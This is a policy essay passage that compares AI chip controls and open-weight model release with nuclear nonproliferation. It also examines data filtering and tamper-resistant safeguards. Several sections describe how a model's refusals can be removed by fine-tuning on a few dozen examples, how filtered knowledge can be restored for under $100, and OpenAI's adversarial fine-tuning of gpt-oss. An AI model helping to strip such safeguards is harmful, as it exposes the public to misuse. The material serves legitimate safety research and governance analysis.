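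Belfield expects some states to object to the agreement as many do to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on the grounds that it unfairly divides the world into those who may have a technology and those who may not. Large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions, and China might see the agreement as hostile. In 2024 he answered that US export controls already denied China all advanced chips, so an agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. That premise has since weakened. In January 2026, the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Suppliers have less to offer in return for safeguards if they relax their rules for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

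### Objections to the comparison

Chips emit no radiation. Sastry and colleagues concede that this makes them harder to detect than nuclear material at ports and borders, and that much of the IAEA's measuring technique would be useless. Serial numbers, records and visits would have to replace it. These tools work poorly on a crate of chips in transit and better at the destination, because a buyer who wants to train a leading model has to install and power thousands of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find an undeclared data centre. Sastry and colleagues are less sure, because an owner could build one underground or inside another industrial site, although they knew of no underground AI supercomputer.

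Critics also point to the range of civilian uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, contrasts nuclear technology, whose most important use in world politics is the bomb, with AI, which has uses in nearly every industry. It recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as better models than the IAEA. Belfield replies that controls need only cover the most advanced AI chips, which make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Such controls would exempt phones and laptops, but they would not separate the dangerous uses of an AI chip from the harmless ones, since a bank and a weapons laboratory could rent the same hardware. Sastry and colleagues accept that enriched uranium has a narrower set of uses.

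A third difficulty is substitution. AI Frontiers argues that the dominance of a few firms is temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up and smugglers have already moved advanced chips past the controls. Sastry and colleagues agree that denying a country chips gives it more reason to build its own supply chain or use larger numbers of weaker chips. Belfield responds that the existing chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that several near-monopolies have kept their high profits despite determined competitors. Both positions can be right, because a temporary monopoly can still last for many years. Supplier control over enrichment was also temporary, but Iran needed almost two decades to turn Khan's drawings into a working cascade.

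The AI Frontiers commentary argues that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so what matters is whether the state has one, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees with performance. It allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might change this, but treats the idea as unproven. This distinction is correct, but it only partly undermines the case for chip controls. Nuclear safeguards have failed at their main task if a state diverts enough uranium for one bomb, but if smugglers obtain 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, the controls have still kept about 99 per cent of the computing power from them. The harder problem is legal, because no physical fact fixes a significant quantity of chips in the way that the IAEA can define one for uranium. Governments would have to negotiate a figure and keep revising it.

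The threat to civil liberties may be the most serious objection. An inspector at a nuclear power station doesn't need to know what people do with the electricity, but an inspector checking whether a data centre is training a forbidden model has to learn something about its customers' work, which may include trade secrets or private data. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a government could use its control over compute to suppress dissent, that companies could try to turn the controls against competitors, and that attackers could target a remote off-switch. Their main remedy is to exclude consumer hardware and monitor only industrial clusters, with independent inspectors and judicial review. This works as long as dangerous uses of compute require an industrial cluster.

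### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, such as better model architectures or training methods. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a worldwide system that could halt training runs above a set number of FLOP, but they expect this progress to soon make any fixed number out of date. They cite work by Anson Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 paper *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months (95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months).

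If the halving time is h months, a capability that takes C FLOP to train today will take C × 2^(−m/h) FLOP after m months. The table applies this formula to a model that first took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, like GPT-4. It again assumes 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, and it uses Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100 chips.

| Date and assumed halving time | Compute for the same capability | Chips for a twelve-week run | Power for the servers |
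|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,500 | 7 MW |
| Two years later, 14 months | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,700 | 2 MW |
| Two years later, 8 months | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 690 | 0.9 MW |
| Two years later, 5 months | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | 200 | 0.25 MW |

The original run would have exceeded a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, which Al Ramiah and colleagues give as an example of an initial ceiling. Two years later, an equally capable model would fall below that limit even at the slowest of these rates. The cost would fall further than the compute, because the number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Ho and colleagues based their estimates on how well models predict text and used data up to 2023, so the rates may differ for newer systems or for a specific dangerous skill.

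Nuclear technology has no close equivalent to the algorithmic progress that reduces the computation needed to train an AI model. Centrifuges made separative work cheaper, as better chips make each operation cheaper, but they did not reduce the amount of work needed to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. Weapons designers need somewhat less material than their predecessors did, but nobody has reduced the requirement by a factor of three every two years.

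Whether this defeats compute controls depends on their purpose. The most advanced developers also benefit from better algorithms, and they have kept increasing the size of their runs. At one doubling every six months, the largest run grows sixteenfold in two years. A regulator who wants to watch only the few companies at the frontier therefore has to raise the threshold, as Belfield assumes will happen, while one who wants to prevent a particular capability has to lower it, by a factor of 3 to 28 on the estimates above. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the threshold whenever tests show a model reaching a given level of capability with less compute than before. No single threshold can serve both aims, and a falling one would cover smaller companies and then university laboratories, causing the intrusion into private work that Sastry and colleagues wanted to avoid.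 They conclude that compute controls mostly influence when a capability spreads and to whom, and that society should use the delay to prepare defences.

### Training across many sites

Detection also depends on developers keeping their chips in one place, which they do because the chips have to pool their corrections so often. Suppose several sites each hold a copy of a model with 100 billion weights, each step takes five seconds, and the links between sites carry 10 gigabits a second. At two bytes per weight, the corrections come to 200 gigabytes, which take 160 seconds to send. If the sites exchanged them after every step, the chips would be idle 97 per cent of the time. In decentralised training, each site instead trains its own copy for many steps and then shares only the total change. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips would be idle only 6 per cent of the time. However, the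 copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about one three-hundredth of the amount used for GPT-4. It was an early demonstration, and developers have had two years to improve the method.

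Splitting a run across sites mainly defeats the search for large buildings. It does not reduce the total number of chips, so a registry or an export ban would work as well as before. Sastry and colleagues think a decentralised run at the frontier would still take enormous resources, and they are probably right. For an older capability, the two kinds of progress combine. In the middle case of the table, a developer needs 690 chips to match a two-year-old model. Split among ten sites, those chips would draw just under 90 kilowatts per site, about as much as the small centrifuge plant that outsiders find so hard to detect.

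### The comparison in the dispute over chip sales

Company leaders used the nuclear comparison in public in 2026, when the US government was deciding which chips China could buy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg at Davos in January that selling such chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He also said the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), which noted that Nvidia is a major investor in his company.

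Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the comparison in a guest lecture at Stanford. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* reports that he thinks the export controls have failed and backfired. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* quotes him as saying that the Chinese company Huawei had a record year in Nvidia's absence and was now exporting its technology.

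Amodei's comparison is stronger than either of the two in the research literature because it equates chips with finished weapons. Khan's sales of centrifuge parts would be a closer precedent, but even that would fit China badly, because Khan's customers had no enrichment industry, whereas China already trains some of the world's best open-weight models. More chips would expand what Chinese companies already do, letting them train larger models and serve more users. Huang's argument also has a gap, because Nvidia would gain little from permission to sell in China if the country already had all the chips it needed.

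## Released weights as material already enriched

Amodei, who likened chip sales to arming North Korea, has also compared AI models with nuclear material. Daalder's *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* reports Amodei's view that the most powerful systems may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear material" more than airplanes or automobiles. For now, Amodei prefers to compare them with cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. If models do come to resemble nuclear material, publishing their weights will be hard to defend, because no government lets a company give enriched uranium to anyone who asks.

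The case for treating released weights as enriched material has four premises:

1. Training is the scarce step in producing an advanced model, because it needs thousands of chips.
2. The weights contain what the training produced.
3. Running or adapting the weights takes far less compute than producing them.
4. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can take them back.

If all four are true, a developer who publishes weights gives every recipient what governments hoped to withhold by controlling chips. The nearest nuclear parallel is a supplier that gives away reactor fuel. A state that starts with uranium enriched to 4 per cent has only a third of the enrichment work for a bomb left to do, even if it has never run a centrifuge.

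### What the recipient gets

Few developers can train frontier models, but the chip controls did not stop China from doing so. Moonshot's Kimi K3 unsettled Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Releasing its weights made far more difference to smaller countries, companies and criminals that could never have trained such a model than to the Chinese government, which could presumably have obtained it from Moonshot anyway.

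Developers can also avoid part of the training without getting anyone's weights. In distillation, they train a model on a stronger model's answers, which they can collect through its API. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei says this takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the leading American ones. Enrichment has no equivalent, since a state cannot obtain uranium-235 by observing another country's reactor.

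A model's weights contain what it learned, but not the data, the training code or the engineers' experience. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people with an open-weight model can therefore use it but not improve on it. On this view, releasing weights is more like giving away enriched uranium than giving away centrifuges. The essay's author was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to publish its work. At the time, they expected AI to take the form of algorithms, so that anyone with the latest one could have become a frontier laboratory.

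A company with a few hundred chips can develop a published model much further than a hobbyist can. The Chinese company DeepSeek has documented one such case in unusual detail, starting with its own model.

### The head start in numbers

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the company's technical report, the main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.66 million chip-hours, and teaching the model to handle long texts took another 119,000. By the rule of thumb, the main run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two steps together would take about eight weeks on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

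A month later the company released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek made it mostly by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base version, the text predictor produced by the main training run. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company reported that this took 147,000 chip-hours, including making an intermediate model and preparing data. The same cluster could do that in three days. A developer who started with the base version therefore had only 5 per cent of the total computation left to do.

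The table compares this with two other DeepSeek models. The last column uses the enrichment formula to give the level of uranium enrichment at which a plant would have the same share of its work left, again assuming a product at 90 per cent and tails at 0.3 per cent.

| Model made by later training | Compute for the later training | Share of the total left after the base version | Uranium with the same share of work left |
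|---|---|---|---|
| V3 as an assistant (December 2024) | 5,000 chip-hours | 0.2% | 88% |
| R1 (January 2025) | 147,000 chip-hours | 5% | 37% |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | more than 10% of the cost of the main run | more than 9% | 20% or lower |

In all three cases, released weights give a larger head start than reactor fuel gives a state seeking a bomb, unless V3.2's later training went far beyond the 10 per cent that DeepSeek gives as a minimum. The figures also leave out DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs, which someone who downloads the weights does not have to repeat.

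However, later training takes a growing share of the total. If it grew to match the main run, a base version would correspond to uranium enriched to only 2.2 per cent. This matters to people who receive only the base version, or who want a skill that the developer did not train. Those who want R1's reasoning have no training left to do, because DeepSeek also published the finished R1.

Compute also measures only part of the difficulty. *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (2025) notes that uranium at 20 per cent has passed through only about half the separation stages needed to reach weapons grade, although the remaining stages process about 25 times less material. R1's later training similarly took little computation, but it depended on a method that DeepSeek's researchers first had to get working. They have since published the method, so the next developer can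 skip much of that effort too.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than training it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. Fine-tuning V3 on 50 examples of 500 tokens each, with five passes through them, would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is about a hundred-millionth of the main run and less than a minute of arithmetic for one chip, although the model is too large to fit on one chip.

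The attack worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. It also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI had never released, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. However, OpenAI can inspect the examples submitted for fine-tuning and refuse to train on them.

### Beyond recall

Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. They have little time to reverse a release; Kimi K3.1 Pro's 5.6 terabytes, for example, take about twelve and a half hours to download at one gigabit a second.

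Governments have reversed transfers of uranium. In December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under its nuclear agreement with the major powers. Inspectors could confirm what left, and Iran no longer had it afterwards. A government that returned a disk of model weights could not prove that it had kept no copy.

Irreversibility gives a developer a reason to wait, because it can publish next month what it withholds today but cannot do the opposite. Suppose that three months of testing have a probability p of finding a danger serious enough to cancel the release. Let H be the net harm if the developer publishes such a model, and B the public benefit lost if it delays a harmless one. Waiting is then better for the public if

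p × H > (1 − p) × B

If p is 5 per cent, the harm has to be more than 19 times the benefit of having the model three months earlier. The harm could easily be that large for a model that can help someone make a pandemic virus, but it is not for one that summarises documents.

Developers often reply that a rival will publish something equivalent anyway. If that happens during the three months, waiting prevents no harm, but the public loses nothing either, since people can use the rival's model. Both sides of the inequality shrink in the same proportion, so the public's best choice stays the same. The developer's interest does change, because it loses users to the rival. This is a reason not to leave the decision to developers alone.

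Delaying a release helps only if tests can find the danger. In a post for Anthropic, Amodei calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and admits that the testing would have to be global to work. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers must demonstrate safety before they can release models more openly. Both schemes apply before the weights are published, when someone can still refuse the release.

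Whether a release defeats chip controls depends on whom the controls are aimed at. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant to that danger whether the models have open weights. He also worries that individuals and groups will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may carry a higher risk there because developers can hardly monitor or restrain their use. So the enriched-material argument adds little to his case for keeping chips from China, though it does support his case for keeping capabilities from small groups.

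### Where the likeness fails

If two states split the 127 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent that one bomb requires, neither has enough. Model weights can be copied, so two people who share them each have the whole model. An analysis in *Foreign Affairs* draws a similar contrast, according to *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, an article on the Romanian news site Digi24.

A bomb destroys its fissile material, whereas running a model leaves the weights unchanged and uses up only electricity and chip time. A state's uranium stock therefore limits how many bombs it can build, but someone who holds weights can keep generating answers indefinitely, limited only by how many the available chips can produce in a day. A thief with one server could have much less power to do harm than a government with a data centre, even if both held identical files.

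Model weights do nothing without hardware, whereas enriched uranium can be dangerous on its own. In 1999, workers at Tokaimura in Japan started a chain reaction by pouring too much enriched uranium solution into one tank. Because weights depend on hardware, governments can still control the hardware after a release, provided that it is scarce enough.

For regulators, the most important feature that model weights lack is a physical threshold, which governments cannot negotiate. In a small piece of fissile material, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they split another nucleus. A sphere's volume grows faster than its surface, so above a certain mass, called the critical mass, the chain reaction sustains itself. The critical mass of a bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium is roughly 50 kg, and a surrounding layer that reflects neutrons lowers it. *An elementary method to determine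 the critical mass of a sphere* derives the critical radius with elementary calculus and a model of neutrons moving at random.

AI law uses thresholds that governments chose. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that this threshold reliably separates high-risk systems from safer ones and cites a proposal to raise it tenfold. Gomes adds that removing a model's safeguards takes too small a change to count as significant modification under the Commission's guidelines, so the person who does it takes on no new duties. A regulator could instead set thresholds for capabilities, such as whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. But the result would depend on the novice, the test and the software around the model, and further fine-tuning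 could change it.

The lack of a threshold also affects what counts as a safe form of release. The uranium-238 in reactor fuel physically prevents a nuclear explosion until an enrichment plant removes most of it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests creates a much weaker barrier if anyone can remove it by fine-tuning the model on a few dozen examples. Researchers are still working on stronger barriers. Until they work, a published model with ordinary refusals is more like weapons-grade uranium in a locked box than like reactor fuel.

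### A design, a blueprint or a culture

Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. They argue that published weights let a person with moderate expertise in machine learning bypass the computing that training requires, whereas a leaked bomb design does not seriously undermine the nonproliferation regime. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who also find "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a capability. AI Frontiers goes further and says that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium, and that computing power is only the closest candidate.

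No single nuclear object fully matches model weights. Weights spread like information, but they also spare whoever obtains them the work of producing them, as enriched material does. Several partial comparisons are still useful because each draws attention to a different control.

Model weights spread as easily as a bomb design. Once a design is public, the government cannot make it secret again. The usual policy is to classify designs while they are secret and rely on controlling fissile material after they leak. For AI, that would mean protecting unpublished weights and controlling the chips that run published ones. But the comparison understates what a recipient gains. After Livermore's physicists finished a design, they would still have needed a reactor, processing plants and several hundred employees to build a bomb. Someone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it within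 hours.

A centrifuge blueprint is closer to released weights in one way, because the centrifuges it describes can be used repeatedly. Khan's drawings helped his customers build plants that could have made material for many bombs, and a published model can also keep producing useful work, including training data for other models. The matching policy is to watch suppliers and smuggling networks for the parts a buyer still needs. But using weights does not take the years of engineering that Khan's customers had to do, and no one can learn how to train the next model from the weights alone. Published training methods and leaked chip designs are more like blueprints.

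The third candidate is a laboratory culture of a dangerous microbe, which grows from a small sample to any quantity. Someone who gives some away keeps the rest, and recipients can breed new strains from it, much as developers fine-tune a model. A culture also needs nutrients and warmth, as weights need chips and power. The comparison fails in one respect, because microbes reproduce unaided and may escape by accident, while a weights file spreads only when a person or program copies it.

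The culture comparison suggests strict checks before a release and better defences afterwards. Klyman and Piliero want companies to assess the risks of advanced models in secure facilities before deployment, as biologists do for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. They also suggest tiers of oversight for the most worrying laboratories. They propose rules of conduct for technology that governments cannot contain. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed not to steal intellectual property by cyberattack, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means. Klyman and Piliero want a similar American and Chinese pledge to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Such a pledge can restrain governments, which have something to lose from breaking it, but not an anonymous person who has downloaded a model.

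The disputants differ most over how much to rely on defences. Supporters of open weights say that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He fears that a capable model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a vaccine campaign takes years. Astral Codex Ten also takes the danger seriously but would wait. It argues that most bioterrorists have been incompetent, so AI will probably cause a few extra deaths before it can cause millions, and those first deaths will panic governments into banning open weights.

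That argument gives too little weight to the fact that a release cannot be undone. A ban passed after the first attack could stop the release of stronger models, but people would still have copies of the model used in the attack. Waiting is reasonable only if the models already in circulation by then cannot do much more harm than that first attack. Astral Codex Ten concedes part of this: attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so a small incident might not come in time.

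### Three cases

A small model on a laptop fits the enriched-uranium comparison badly. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 200 chips for twelve weeks. Many companies and some universities could afford that, so chip controls could do little to prevent it. Compressed to half a byte per weight, the file takes up 4 gigabytes. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on ordinary computers, where a cloud company cannot monitor their use. A culture that grows in any kitchen is a better comparison. Controls on specialised hardware cannot reach the user, so the risk depends on whether such a small model can do anything dangerous, which someone has to find out before its release.

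All four premises of the argument hold well for a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Only a few companies can train one, and publishing the weights spares everyone else that work and cannot be undone. The comparison with uranium is most useful here, although the recipient still needs several specialised chips to run the model at a tolerable speed, and many more to serve a large number of users or fine-tune it extensively. A hospital, a start-up or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent enough chips to run the model. A teenager with a laptop cannot run it well, but may be able to use it through a company that sells access for a small fee.

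Rules on open release would not stop a state from stealing the weights of an unpublished frontier model and keeping them to itself. The proper defence is the strong cybersecurity that Sastry and colleagues recommend. Such a theft can be dangerous even though only one more party holds the weights. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services, and a stolen model could serve them just as well.

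Stolen weights are most like partly enriched uranium when the thief is a state with its own data centres and engineers, the equivalent of centrifuges. Such a state can run the model on a large scale, remove its refusals and continue its training, so it gets the full benefit of the training already done. The victim may never learn of the theft because the original file is still in place, whereas an inspector who weighs a store of uranium should notice when a bomb's worth has gone.

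## Weights released in a form meant to resist misuse

After the Second World War, American officials hoped that other countries could have fissile material in a form that would run a reactor but would not easily make a bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department published in March 1946, proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry and license the safe parts to governments and companies. The report classed plants that used or made large amounts of fissile material as dangerous unless the material was "denatured", or mixed with another isotope of the same element that made it unsuitable for explosives. Small reactors running on denatured uranium-235 or plutonium could count as safe.

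### Denatured uranium and plutonium

A recipient cannot remove the denaturing isotope chemically and would need an isotope separation plant, which in 1946 meant one like Oak Ridge. The State Department (1946) announced on 9 April that General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, had gathered the project's leading scientists to assess how much safety denaturing gave, after the press began asking about it. The department added that the report had never claimed denaturing alone would be enough, and that such a claim would be false.

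Denaturing worked much less well for plutonium than for uranium. Plutonium-240, the isotope that makes plutonium less suitable for weapons, builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. It releases neutrons that tend to start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. This makes a bomb harder to design and less reliable, but still possible. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The IAEA now treats almost every isotopic mix of plutonium as usable in weapons.

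The idea survived for uranium. The IAEA classes uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 as low-enriched, and a bomb made directly from it would need an impractically large amount. The 20 per cent line is a convention, since the critical mass rises gradually as enrichment falls. Since 1978 the United States has helped research reactors abroad switch from weapons-grade fuel to fuel just below 20 per cent, although making that fuel takes 91 per cent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Governments accept this risk because the remaining 9 per cent requires an enrichment plant, which few states have.

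### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer who wants to publish weights in a comparable form has two options. One is to remove text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, the main training run on text, so that the model never learns the subject. The other is to train the model as usual and then add safeguards designed to survive later fine-tuning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the first option by training several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used a keyword list to flag documents related to biological threats. For the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main dataset and 9 per cent of a smaller one used at the end of training. For a milder version, they used a second program to check the flagged documents in the smaller dataset and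 kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with exam questions on legitimate biology related to weapons work. They first removed questions that could be answered without knowing the biology, because always picking the longest option scored 46 per cent on the original four-option test. On a harder version that prevented the models from comparing options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens about the missing subject, and the filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training.

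The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the passage can read it without the model's help. This is only partly reassuring, because a capable model can explain a hard passage and combine it with others. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers not to rely on filtering alone, although it calls filtering one of the most durable defences available.

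Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to do anything dangerous. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text as poorly as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These figures measure how much medicine the models failed to learn, not how much work it would take to teach them.

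In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a step to filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at medicine. At 1 billion weights, the resulting model had to be fine-tuned on 2.09 million tokens of medical text before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. Even after the larger models had caught up at predicting medical text, they did worse on medical exam questions than filtered models given the same fine-tuning.

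### Safeguards added after training

The second option is cheaper for developers because it starts from a finished model. One method, TAR, published by Tamirisa and colleagues in 2024, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make such fine-tuning less effective. Another, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal calculations when it deals with a harmful subject. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

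In tests on ordinary questions, circuit breaking suppressed the unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering. It also stopped models from using a supplied passage that contained the answer. But it quickly lost its effect under fine-tuning, even when the new text had nothing to do with biology. A company that adapts such a model for its own customers could therefore remove the safeguard without meaning to. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did best overall, though no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

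These safeguards have much the same weakness as denatured plutonium, because the dangerous content is still there. Rathi and Radford argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it.

Such safeguards are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of reproducible evaluation and offers a common test, which it applies to 21 open-weight models using nine kinds of attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names two techniques as the most important for open releases: careful selection of training data, and audits in which testers can alter the weights as an attacker would.

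### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They then compared the modified model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

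The altered model improved considerably in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and did about as well as o3 on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit. It barely improved at hacking, and neither it nor o3 completed any simulated-network exercise without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that an attacker could not bring gpt-oss to the High level in either field.

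This result does not show that gpt-oss has a barrier like the uranium-238 in reactor fuel. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI removed the model's refusals and found that it was still not capable enough to worry the company. They also found that other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests, so publishing it added little risk. They warned that a series of such small additions could still bring open-weight models to a dangerous level, and thought even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

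OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological text out of the training data and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. These cuts seem to have made little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without them. This is weak evidence against stricter filtering, since a model can still learn most of the subject from half of a large collection. Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss on the filtered-out text, and acknowledge that doing so might have made it more capable.

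### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Someone with a filtered model needs compute and suitable data to restore what the developer left out, much as a state with low-enriched reactor fuel needs an enrichment plant to make weapons-grade uranium. The comparison depends on whether the compute or the data is scarce enough to act as a second chokepoint.

The most direct evidence on compute comes from models that predict the properties of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion weights without any viral proteins. Filtering made the largest model clearly worse on viruses but left it about as good on everything else. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep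 Ignorance* filter would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

The table compares these results. The studies used different tests of recovery, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

| Study and largest model | Fine-tuning needed | Share of original training tokens | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% | about 10 hours |
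| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 0.25–0.4% | 12 to 20 hours |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion, filtering alone | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% | seconds |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion, with suppression | 2.1 million tokens | 0.01% | under a minute |

All these shares are far below the 9 per cent of enrichment work that remains for uranium enriched to 20 per cent, or the 29 per cent that remains for reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent.

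The cost would be higher for a larger model. Restoring a subject to a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would take about 6,000 chip-hours, or $25,000 at $4 an hour, if it required 0.06 per cent of the original tokens. At 0.4 per cent, it would take 42,000 chip-hours, or about $170,000. Nobody knows whether these shares hold at that size, and the evidence from small models conflicts. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a bigger one.

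Even $170,000 is far less than the $20 million Kemp estimated for a small centrifuge plant, and an attacker can rent chips instead of building anything. The need for compute could stop a hobbyist from restoring a large model, but it would not stop a state or a well-funded criminal group.

Data is the more promising chokepoint. O'Brien and colleagues think that good fine-tuning data may become the main obstacle, because anyone who can afford a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably afford thousands. The dataset they used belongs to a collection of biology, chemistry and hacking datasets and exams that cost more than $200,000 to create. Data that would really help someone build a weapon might take rarer expertise to assemble. The amount could also matter, since 0.4 per cent of 30 trillion tokens is 120 billion, the equivalent of more than a million books, and few narrow subjects have that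 much written about them.

This obstacle disappears when the data are already public, as most protein sequences are, so the protein study left the cost of collecting them out of its estimate. Controlling data might still help, according to the study, because its models could not become good at a family of viruses by learning only from other families. A government could restrict new data on the most dangerous viruses before anyone publishes it, but it could do little about data that researchers have already shared.

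Data and weights can also be copied, which makes the second barrier much weaker than an enrichment plant. A state has to repeat the enrichment for every batch, but once one person restores a filtered model and publishes it, everyone else can download it. The barrier therefore has to stop the most capable person willing to publish, not just most users. The effort needed to restore a model, as measured so far, is far too small to do that. Filtering can still delay the first restoration and, until someone shares a restored version, keep the knowledge from people who lack the skill to restore it themselves.

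### Narrow knowledge and general skills

Supporters of filtering can reply that it need not work for every danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small part of its training data, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. They tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. On this view, filtering suits virology because a model cannot work out the details of a particular virus from general reading.

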